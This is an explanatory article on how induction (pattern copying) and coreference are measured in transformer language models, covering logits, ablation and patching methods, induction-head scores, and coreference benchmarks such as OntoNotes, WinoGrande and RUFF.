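# Induction and coreference in language models: how they are measured and whether they rely on separate late layers

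## What are induction and coreference, and what is a layer?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Good predictions often depend on something much earlier in the same text, and induction and coreference are two cases of this. Induction is the habit of continuing a pattern that has already appeared. Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. A short text can call for both:

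> Anna gave Peter the password, zorp blick tam. Peter typed zorp blick tam, and Anna thanked him.

If the text stops after the second "blick", nothing in English favours "tam" as the next word, since both words are nonsense. But "tam" followed the first "blick", and a model that therefore gives "tam" a high probability is showing induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule as predicting B after "A B ... A", whatever A and B are. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the rule yields "sat on the mat". The rule ignores meaning. After the second "Peter" in the password text, it favours "the" because "the" followed the first "Peter", and other parts of the model have to outweigh that for "typed" to be more probable than "the".

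Now suppose the text stops after "thanked". The natural next word is "him", which can't be copied because it appears nowhere earlier. "Him" fits because Anna did the thanking, Peter is the other person in the story, and Peter is usually a man's name. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call expressions like "Peter" and "him" mentions. Two mentions corefer when they refer to the same entity, and the earlier one, here "Peter", is the pronoun's antecedent.

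Agreement in number and gender narrows down the possible antecedents but does not always leave only one. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrators to tell which one "they" means.

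Matching words therefore don't reliably indicate coreference. "Washington" may be a state in one sentence and a president in the next, while "International Business Machines" and "IBM" refer to the same company. But when a writer repeats a name, as with "Anna" in the password text, the second mention both matches the first and corefers with it. An experiment that uses names has to account for this, because a model could answer correctly through either word matching or coreference.

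A language model outputs probabilities, not a statement that "him" means Peter. Researchers infer what they can about coreference from which pronoun or continuation the model gives the higher probability.

### Tokens, probabilities and logits

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A nonsense word like "zorp" would probably be split into several tokens, and the induction rule would then apply to those pieces. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation.

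Behind each probability is a raw score, the logit. A function known as softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities. For "all" and "the" the difference is ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29, regardless of the other tokens. Many studies report this logit difference between a right answer and a chosen wrong one, here "him" minus "her". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures, partly because it cancels out anything that raises both answers equally, such as a component that only signals that a pronoun comes next. But the difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they advise checking the two answers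 separately as well.

### What a layer does

The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. There are usually 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the transformer chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has an attention block of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which the textbook calls a "feedforward layer".

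Every head and every MLP block adds its output to a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer it is simply a sum:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector to logits. Because the conversion is linear, each logit is also a sum, with a term for each head, each MLP block and the embedding (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Models also rescale the vector along the way, so a logit splits into these terms only if the scale is held fixed. A component's direct effect is its own term in the sum. Its total effect also includes the changes its output causes in later layers.

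An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension for numerical stability, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions the head attends to can be separated from what it carries over from them.

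An induction head is an attention head that, at a repeated token, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. At the second "blick", it attends mostly to the first "tam", which it can locate because an earlier head has recorded at that position that the previous token was "blick". Induction itself is a behaviour rather than a component, and observing it does not by itself establish which components produced it. At "thanked", a different head, or conceivably the same one, might attend to "Peter" and carry over the information that he is male, rather than his name.

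An MLP block applies two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It works on one position at a time, so it can transform information that attention heads have moved to that position but cannot get information from other positions. A transformer can therefore use information from earlier tokens only through attention, whether for induction or for resolving pronouns.

Each token in these models also attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector never depends on later ones. Jurafsky and Martin use the pair "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "... because it was too wide". The model's vectors at "it" are identical in the two sentences, so a difference in what "it" refers to can appear only at "tired" or "wide", or later. A description of where a model resolves a pronoun therefore needs a position in the text as well as a layer.

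"Early", "middle" and "late" have no agreed boundaries. A reasonable convention is to divide the layers into thirds, so that the late layers are the last four of 12, or the last 32 of 96, but some studies draw the line elsewhere. Two features of the design make it hard to say what a given layer does. First, information stays in the residual stream unless a later component removes it, so the layer that writes "Peter is male" could be far from the layer that uses it. Second, each layer has several parts. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block, and an effect found for a whole layer might come from one head, from the MLP block, or from several parts together.

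### Ablation and patching

To find out what a component does, researchers overwrite its output during a run and measure how the prediction changes. The methods differ in what they replace the output with.

Zero ablation sets the output to zero. The question is whether the behaviour survives when the component adds nothing at all.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output on a text with its average output over a set of texts. This keeps the part of the output that is the same for every text, and tests whether the behaviour depends on what the component computes from the particular text.

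Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, often a random one. This tests whether the behaviour survives when the component supplies realistic information from the wrong text.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one text into a run on another, usually one that differs in a single respect. Researchers use it to find which components carry that difference.

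Path patching is narrower because it sends the copied activation to only one later component, while all the others still receive the original. Researchers can use it to determine whether one component influences another directly or only through something in between.

The choice of ablation method can change the measured effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zeros are typically unlike any activations that occurred in training, so a collapse after zero ablation may partly reflect the unfamiliar input to later layers. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model on the average, while resample ablation runs the model on many different replacements and averages the effects. The two methods can give different results because later layers are not linear.

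In the password text, replacing "Peter" with "Clara" in both places makes "her" the natural word after "thanked". Patching copies one layer's output at "thanked" from the Clara run into the Peter run. If the logit difference between "him" and "her" falls, that output carried something about the person being thanked. It may have carried only gender, not who did what, because patching can trace only what differs between the two texts. For induction, one would change the first "tam" to "dex", end the text after the second "blick", and see which components, when patched, shift the prediction from "tam" to "dex".

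Patching an entire component changes the input to every later component that reads from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes patching a single connection as "more surgical" for this reason. Suppose altering head A changes the answer and a later head B is also involved. A might affect the answer only through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases, but path patching can.

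### Why the two might share machinery

Induction and coreference both need attention to retrieve something from earlier text, so a model could plausibly use the same heads for both. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that "copy" a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings, and they consider this copying in a meaningful sense. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones. If so, choosing a pronoun might be a loose form of copying, with "him" standing in for "Peter".

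On the other hand, induction works even on nonsense because it only needs matching tokens, whereas choosing "him" depends on who is who and, in the city council sentence, on knowledge of the world. Coreference could therefore require quite different heads, or a lot of computation in the MLP blocks. The two behaviours might also share early layers that record which token stands where, then rely on separate late layers to turn that information into an answer. The definitions alone can't tell us which of these is true, so it has to be tested.

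### Contributing, being needed, being specific

Suppose a model gets worse at choosing pronouns after someone alters a late layer. Someone could then make at least three claims: that the layer contributes to pronoun choice, that the layer is necessary for pronoun choice, and that the layer is specific to pronoun choice.

Contribution is the easiest claim to support, because it requires only that the layer adds something to the logit difference or that altering the layer shifts it. The size of the contribution is a separate question, and Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads contribute "some" of a behaviour separately from the evidence that they contribute the majority.

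Saying that a model needs a component for a behaviour is a stronger claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Patching can test a version of each property. Copying activations from a corrupted text into a run on the clean text shows what the model needs to keep the behaviour, and copying from clean to corrupted shows what is enough to restore it.

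The two tests can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with a toy case. If an answer requires both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking one changes nothing, even though both may contribute on every ordinary run. Real models can behave somewhat like this second case, because later components sometimes partly compensate when an earlier one fails (self-repair). A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a layer plays no part. Restoring can also be misleading for late layers. A late component taken from a clean run has already received clean input from everything before it, so restoring it may bring back the answer even though earlier layers did most of the computation.

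Neither test establishes specificity, the claim that a layer is needed for one behaviour and little else. If removing a layer ruins every prediction the model makes, the layer is needed for pronouns only in the sense that it is needed for everything. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar point about models that refuse harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, one may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the refusal mechanism. The gap seems common in the field. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. They picked the ten deliberately, but a second audit of thirty papers found the same omission.

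To support specificity, researchers have to measure at least two behaviours under the same damage. The most persuasive pattern is a double dissociation, where damaging X harms induction but not pronoun choice, and damaging Y does the reverse. Half of this pattern is much less convincing, because if damaging a layer harms only pronoun choice, pronoun choice may be more fragile than induction, and the same amount of damage almost anywhere might have produced the same result.

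## How is induction-style copying measured?

Researchers usually measure induction by giving the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy, then checking how much better it predicts the copy than the first block. The model has no basis for predicting the first block, but it can find almost every token of the copy by looking back. Researchers need a separate measure for each behaviour to test whether the same damage affects the two differently.

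### The induction gain

Researchers score a prediction by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Uniform guessing gives each token a probability of 1/50,257, which costs ln(50,257), or about 10.8 nats. Suppose a model guessed uniformly throughout the first block and then gave the right token a probability of 0.9 throughout the second. Its average loss would fall from 10.8 nats to 0.1. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calls this fall the induction gain:

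induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

Wang uses blocks of 128 tokens and averages over 32 prompts. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. The first-block loss is worse than uniform guessing because the model learned from ordinary text and gives most random tokens less than an equal share of the probability. The second-block loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.81 for the right token.

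The effect of an ablation is then the share of this gain that it destroys:

share destroyed = 1 − (gain after ablation / gain before ablation)

When Wang mean-ablated five induction heads in GPT-2 small, the losses became 12.51 and 7.65 nats. The gain fell to 4.86, so the ablation destroyed 1 − 4.86/12.40, or 60.8%, of it. The gain is logarithmic, so the remaining 39% is not the share of tokens that the model still copies. At a loss of 7.65 nats, the typical probability of the right token is about 1 in 2,100.

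The share of the gain destroyed needs controls, because an ablation could damage the model in general. Wang also ablated random sets of five heads from the same layers, which typically destroyed 0.5% of the gain. Ablating the five induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats, so their effect on copying was fairly selective. Reporting the loss on both blocks also helps reveal general damage. When Wang deleted two directions from GPT-2 small's residual stream, 87.4% of the gain was destroyed, but the loss on the first block rose from 12.56 to 18.40 nats. The model could not have copied the tokens in that block, so some of the 87.4% reflects general damage. In GPT-Neo-125M, a similar-sized model from another family, ablating random heads destroyed more than 60% of the gain, and Wang treats the results for that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

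A small share is harder to interpret. Ablating the top five induction heads of GPT-2 medium removes only 4.7% of its gain. But when Wang ablated a group of 47 heads that included those five, the model lost 93.4% of the gain, and ablating the other 42 alone removed 75.4%. So the model keeps most of its gain without the five heads as long as the rest are intact, though the five may still contribute.

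Olsson and colleagues use random tokens rather than ordinary text to rule out a simpler kind of head, one that attends to any earlier token that would plausibly come next. Random tokens also make the match nearly unambiguous. In a block of 128 tokens drawn from 50,257, the chance that any token appears twice is only about 15%, so a token in the copy almost always has a single earlier occurrence. However, each token recurs exactly 128 positions later, so a head that always attended 127 positions back would attend to the right token without matching anything. Varying the block length would expose such a head.

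### Scores for single heads

The induction gain describes the whole model. To find the heads that might be responsible for it, researchers score each head on prefix matching and copying, the two properties in Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second block, to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Many papers simply call it the induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives it as

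score = 1/(N − 1) × sum of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where N is the length of the block and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In "A B C D E A B C D E", N is 5 and the second A is at position 6, so the formula looks up the attention to position 2, which is B. A head that always puts all its attention in the right place scores 1. Researchers choose different tokens and block lengths (1,000 common tokens in this case, 128 uniformly random ones in Wang's), so small differences between papers' scores mean little.

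Prefix matching measures where a head attends but not what it does with the information. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained one model with a billion parameters in the ordinary way and another, called HAPAX, in which they left a token out of the loss whenever an earlier pair of matching tokens would have predicted it, so HAPAX gained little from learning to copy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in HAPAX, six lowered the probability of the token they should have been copying. Even in the ordinary model, two of the top ten did.

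The copying score measures this second property. One version passes a head's output through the unembedding and reads off the attended token's logit. Another uses only the weights, taking the matrix that maps an attended token to the head's effect on every logit and dividing the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that positive eigenvalues correspond to raising the attended token's own logit, and that an ideal copying head scores 1. The weights-only score doesn't measure where the head attends, so it complements prefix matching but can't replace it.

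Even a head that does well on both may contribute little to the final prediction, or other heads may do the same job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much they add directly to the right token on random repeats. Two heads with high induction scores were among the top 20, but most of the heads it had identified for choosing between names also affected the next token. Copying random tokens therefore involves more heads than those researchers label as induction heads.

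### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues also compute a broader measure, the in-context learning score, on ordinary text. It is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative if the model predicts better with more context, but papers often reverse the subtraction and report the improvement as a positive number. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) does this and also averages each loss over a range of positions (40–60 and 490–510), so that a few unusual tokens don't distort the result.

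In Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50 before induction heads formed, and about 0.4 nats lower afterwards. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the actual token at position 500 about 1.5 times the probability it gives the one at position 50.

The score does not separate copying from other uses of context, such as working out the topic. Şahin and colleagues suggest that it mostly reflects copying. In the ordinary model, the improvement from the 50th token to the 500th rose suddenly during training, while in HAPAX it got worse. But when they kept only texts in which copying could predict neither token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

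Another weakness is that the score is a difference, so it can grow when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads increased in-context learning by this measure. They attribute this to tokens that are predictable from both general knowledge and context, since context improves those predictions more when an ablation has damaged the general knowledge. Kapl and colleagues found a similar effect without ablation when they compared an ordinary model with a looped one, which runs the same block of layers several times. The looped model's loss fell more over the course of a text but was still higher at the end.

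### Do higher scores mean greater reliance?

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads through training and then tested whether the models relied on them more. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each in four variants. The baseline variant saw only natural text. The others also saw snippets made of 20 random tokens, a space, and those 20 tokens repeated. The repeated tokens were in the same order in the induction variant, in reverse order in the anti-induction variant, and in either order at random in the balanced variant. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of following a snippet, and this chance declined steadily to zero. Models of the same size had the same training compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

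At the two smaller sizes, the snippets moved the first strong induction heads about two or three layers earlier and slightly increased their number. At 1 billion parameters, the baseline model instead had the earliest and highest peaks, and it had 12 heads with positive scores, compared with 6 in the best snippet variant. Sabry and Belz say the snippets reliably increase induction-head activity, but this fits only the smaller models. Training on reversed snippets produced almost no backward copying.

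To measure reliance, they zeroed the output of the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score. With a minimum of one head per layer, this came to exactly one head in every layer at all three sizes. They then tested the models on 19 simple tasks with ten examples in the prompt, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, and repeated the test with random heads. Sabry and Belz report the following changes in score, first for induction heads and then for random heads:

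| Training variant | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| Induction | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| Anti-induction | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| Balanced | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Removing the induction heads hurt the baseline model most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few heads that the model depends on, whereas the snippets tend to produce redundant ones. On this reading, stronger or earlier induction scores don't imply that a model relies more on its induction heads.

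The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the smallest size, removing random heads improved the baseline model by 17%, so chance effects may be nearly as large as the effect being measured. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the change from removing random heads reverses the order, with the induction variant losing 14.1 points, the balanced one 12.5 and the baseline 10.4. At 1 billion, the baseline model has both the strongest scores and the greatest reliance, so the two measures agree. The ablation was also imprecise, since only 3 of the 12 heads removed from the smallest baseline model had a positive induction score.

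Wang's result for GPT-2 medium supports the same general point more directly because it concerns copying itself. The model's five heads with the highest induction scores were almost dispensable. Sabry and Belz's ablations address a separate question, whether induction heads matter for simple tasks.

### Heads on ordinary text

A head that copies random tokens may do something different on real text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for examining this, which shows the passages of ordinary text on which a head is most active and computes the induction score on ordinary text instead of random strings. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) has since made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. One example is a head in a small Qwen model that tracks the repeated species name "Glenea anticepunctata"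 much as it would a random string.

Luger and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found attention heads that match tokens approximately. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so exact matching can't explain this. The head appears to match the vowel sound at the end of the line, then copy the line break that came next, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The standard induction score misses these matches because it counts only exact token matches. A test on random tokens would also miss them, because random tokens have no rhymes or translations. It is a separate question whether such heads retrieve a meaning rather than a token.

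The tool also shows that a narrow test can give a misleading picture of what a head does. Earlier work had identified a head that attends from one line break to the previous one to work out the width of a line. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the passages that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that its single, more general function is to identify what the model is about to mention again, but they are not fully convinced.

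These case studies of a few heads rely largely on attention patterns and on which internal features contribute to them. They don't establish how much the model depends on any of the heads, but they give good reason to doubt that a head's score on random repeats describes its main function.

### What a good score on random repeats supports

A large induction gain is strong evidence that a model can continue an exact repeat of arbitrary material. The model needs certain heads for this kind of copying if ablating them removes most of the gain and ablating similar, randomly chosen heads does not. Without an ablation, high prefix-matching and copying scores show only that a head is suited to take part in the copying.

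None of this shows how much a model copies in natural text. Şahin and colleagues tested their models on repeated passages from Wikipedia. HAPAX's accuracy on these rose early in training, but its best result was no better than its early accuracy on passages without repetition. It was probably predicting the text from knowledge of the language, so a test on natural repeats needs a comparison with unrepeated text. Natural text also contains misleading matches. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter" in the phase of training when induction heads formed.

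After 5,000 training steps, HAPAX completed 13.3% of random repeats correctly, against 93.7% for the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. It reached 93.5%, so the loss of copying did not come simply from training on fewer tokens. They then tested the fully trained models on 34 tasks that normally require a new answer rather than a copied one, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. HAPAX averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues removed prompts whose examples contained the right answer, HAPAX did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Accuracy was low for both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model must become good at copying before it can learn tasks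 from examples.

Induction heads may still matter for such tasks in models that have them. Kapl and colleagues ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in an ordinary model, a looped one, and a "grown" one, which started with few layers and gained more by duplication during training. Performance on tasks with examples fell more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads, which carry information about which task to perform, also remained important. The role of induction heads in learning from examples seems to depend on a model's architecture and training, so researchers have to measure it on the tasks themselves.

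## How is coreference measured?

Coreference is harder to score than induction, where the right token is the one that followed the same text earlier. People first have to decide which expressions refer to the same thing, and researchers then have to choose what the model should produce. In the most demanding tests, the model groups all the mentions in a document by what they refer to. In others, it picks the antecedent of a single pronoun or predicts which pronoun comes next. Copying can help with all of these tasks, so a good score does not necessarily mean that the model has worked out which expressions refer to the same thing.

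### Linking all the mentions in a document

The best-known dataset for linking mentions is OntoNotes, a collection of news, conversations, web pages and biblical text in which experts marked coreference by hand. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) quotes an OntoNotes sentence about scientists who are sure that "they" will identify an airman and return "him" home to "his family wherever they might be". The correct clusters group "this airman" with "him" and "his", "scientists" with the first "they", and "his family" with the second "they". A system that linked identical words would wrongly join the two uses of "they".

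The standard score, CoNLL F1, is the average of three others:

CoNLL F1 = (MUC + B³ + CEAF) / 3

Each of the three is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (how much of the correct answer the system found) and precision (how much of the system's answer is correct). They differ in what they count.

MUC counts links. It takes n − 1 links to hold a cluster of n mentions together, and each extra piece into which the system breaks the cluster costs one link:

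MUC recall = sum of (mentions in cluster − pieces) / sum of (mentions in cluster − 1)

Both sums run over the correct clusters. If a system joins "this airman" to "him" but misses "his", it leaves the cluster of three in two pieces, and recall for that cluster is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. Precision uses the same formula with the correct and predicted clusters swapped.

For each mention, B³ calculates the share of its correct cluster that the system recovered, then averages these shares. In the same example, the shares are 2/3 for "this airman", 2/3 for "him" and 0 for "his", so recall is 4/9. CEAF pairs each correct cluster with at most one predicted cluster and measures how well the two clusters in each pair overlap.

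The three scores can differ widely. Suppose a document mentions ten people ten times each, and a system puts all 100 mentions into one cluster. It finds all 90 correct links and adds only nine false ones, so its MUC score is 95%, even though it doesn't distinguish between any of the people. Its B³ score is 18% and its CEAF score is 3%, which gives a CoNLL F1 of 39%. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports a milder case in Bengali, where a model scored 96.56 on MUC, 66.79 on B³ and 36.74 on CEAF. The average, 66.70, looks respectable even though the model links far too many mentions.

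Porada reran five leading systems on OntoNotes and reproduced the best published score among them, 83.3, which came from a model with 13 billion parameters. Most of the improvement over the previous five years disappeared when the systems used the same underlying language model, so better coreference methods explain little of it.

Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, describe a more recent competition on 27 datasets in 19 languages. The winner, an ensemble of seven models trained for the task, averaged 77.11. A version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned to write cluster labels into the text reached 74.32. A year earlier, the best specialised system had led the best large language model by 13 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was given only detailed instructions and up to three examples per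 dataset. It scored 46.19, below the organisers' much older baseline system at 54.54. Even on the three English datasets, it scored between 55.3 and 63.0, a few points below the baseline on each.

Claude Haiku 4.5 could get that result without often misunderstanding who is who. The trained systems had learned each dataset's annotation rules, and a model can lose many points by following slightly different ones. A model may also use different components to write cluster labels than to predict the next word.

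### Choosing a pronoun's antecedent

The sentences about the city council and the demonstrators are a Winograd schema, a pair in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. The original Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 problems, each with two candidate antecedents. Researchers report accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Using pairs guards against simple rules, because a model that always chose the nearer noun, or always the subject, would give the same answer to both sentences and get exactly one right.

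WinoGrande is a much larger set of about 44,000 problems, written by crowdworkers in the same style but with a blank instead of a pronoun. In one, "The door opened louder than the window" because the ___ "had less grease on its hinges". *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers also used a filter to remove problems that a model could solve from statistical associations between words. Human accuracy on the test set is 94%.

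Flaws in the test account for some of the missing 6%. When Ojastu and colleagues translated the 1,767 test problems into Estonian, they found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Even after they corrected these, two people checking the translation disagreed about which problems had no clear answer. One listed 22 and the other 106, with only eight in common. Small differences between models near the top of the scale therefore mean little.

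GAP takes its passages from Wikipedia instead of using invented sentences. One passage lists a painter's subjects as "King Edward VII, Czar Nicholas II of Russia and his wife Alexandra", and the system has to decide whether "his" refers to Edward or Nicholas. Researchers usually report F1 over individual links between pronouns and names, both overall and separately for masculine and feminine pronouns. Porada keeps only the passages where exactly one of the two names is correct and reports accuracy.

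Large language models do well on Winograd schemas, and some of the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge declared it solved in 2023. In Porada's tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 82% of the schemas correctly when given 32 examples in its prompt. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so models could probably do better by 2026.

### Predicting the next pronoun

The third kind of test is the closest to what a language model ordinarily does. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, built a dataset called RUFF to test whether a model keeps using the right pronoun for a person, which they call pronoun fidelity. It contains more than 5 million short texts about people in 60 occupations. The following text is adapted from an example by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*:

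> The technician thought that they were having a bad day. The customer was full of energy; she had slept well. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair.

A model that has connected the technician with "they" will correctly predict "they". Trinley and colleagues call this connection binding. A model that repeats the latest pronoun will predict "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician will predict "he". Because the three rules give different answers, a wrong answer is evidence of its cause. Trinley and colleagues also built texts in which two of the rules agree and the third differs, and found signs of all three inside the models they examined.

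In this text, though, induction gives the right answer too. The word before the blank is "that", and the first "that" came before "they", so a model could predict "they" without connecting it to the technician. Other RUFF texts don't have such a match. In one, an accountant has eaten a big meal "so her stomach was full", and the later blank follows "asked about". Anyone using RUFF to separate coreference from induction would have to check for these matches and remove them.

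To score a model, Gautam and colleagues fill the blank with each of four pronouns ("he", "she", "they" and the newer "xe", in the appropriate form) and compute the probability of each completed text. They take the most probable version as the model's answer. Guessing would get 25% right, and two people who completed 600 of the texts each got 99.8% right.

Distractors are sentences about a second person with a different pronoun, like the customer above. The study's main result is that adding one lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. For example, a model that dropped from 90% to 56% would have lost 34 points, or 38% of its correct answers. The study covered 37 versions of models from nine families, with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. They include BERT, RoBERTa, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2, all released by 2023, so the figure is not direct evidence about the strongest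 models of 2026.

The average also combines two kinds of model. Encoder models such as BERT can use the words on both sides of a blank, while decoder models such as Llama 2 process text from left to right, like the models described so far. With five distractor sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time, compared with 87% for MosaicBERT, an encoder with about 137 million parameters. Gautam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that processing text in both directions helps encoders connect the two mentions of the accountant, and that training on next-word prediction may make decoders favour recent words.

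They also checked whether each error repeated the distractor's pronoun or followed the model's bias, which they measured by its prediction for the last sentence alone. They excluded texts where the bias matched the distractor's pronoun, since the two causes would then look the same. Between 74% and 93% of the remaining errors fell into one of these two groups. In decoder models, the share that repeated the distractor's pronoun rose with each added sentence, to just under 85%. Larger models generally repeated it more often than smaller ones and relied less on bias.

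*GRUFF* (2026), a German version of the test, also finds that distractors cut accuracy sharply, even though German marks gender on more words and so gives a model more clues. In most errors, the model again repeats the distractor's pronoun. Trinley and colleagues say pronoun fidelity is still difficult for leading models, but the models they examine, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are a year or two old.

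A model could get every answer on RUFF right by copying the first pronoun in the text, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. That pronoun is always correct because the technician always comes first and the customer second. The missing pronoun also has the same grammatical form as the one in the first sentence, so the model never has to turn "she" into "her". Errors are therefore more informative than correct answers. Predicting "they" for the technician could come from binding or copying, but repeating "she" is clearly a failure of coreference.

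### What does a score mean?

These tests can rank systems in different orders, which suggests that they don't measure a single ability. Porada compared how well Llama 3.1 and Maverick, a smaller system trained on OntoNotes, handle pronouns in six datasets of ordinary text and five in the Winograd style. Llama 3.1 scored higher on the original Winograd schemas, which researchers designed to be especially hard, with 82% to Maverick's 71%. But Maverick scored higher on ordinary text, with 90% to Llama's 84% on OntoGUM and 94% to 88% on PreCo, which consists of English exam passages.

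Missing simple clues such as gender and number doesn't seem to explain why Llama 3.1 performs differently on ordinary pronouns and Winograd schemas. Ordinary pronouns depend on these clues, which Winograd schemas deliberately avoid. When Porada stated the gender in the prompt, accuracy rose from 86% to 87%, and stating the number lowered it to 85%. Stating the answer raised it to 99%, so the model could use information given in that form.

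Winograd schemas may also suit language models because they can be solved by substitution. A model can replace "they" with "the council" and then with "the demonstrators" and choose the more probable sentence, which is very close to the task it was trained on. Porada offers this only as a hypothesis. If it is right, a high score on Winograd schemas partly reflects knowledge of which events are likely, and researchers can't assume the same model tracks people well through a long text. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. By one estimate that Porada cites, up to 30% of the original Winograd problems appear in the training data of Llama and other models, compared with almost none of OntoNotes, WinoGrande and GAP.

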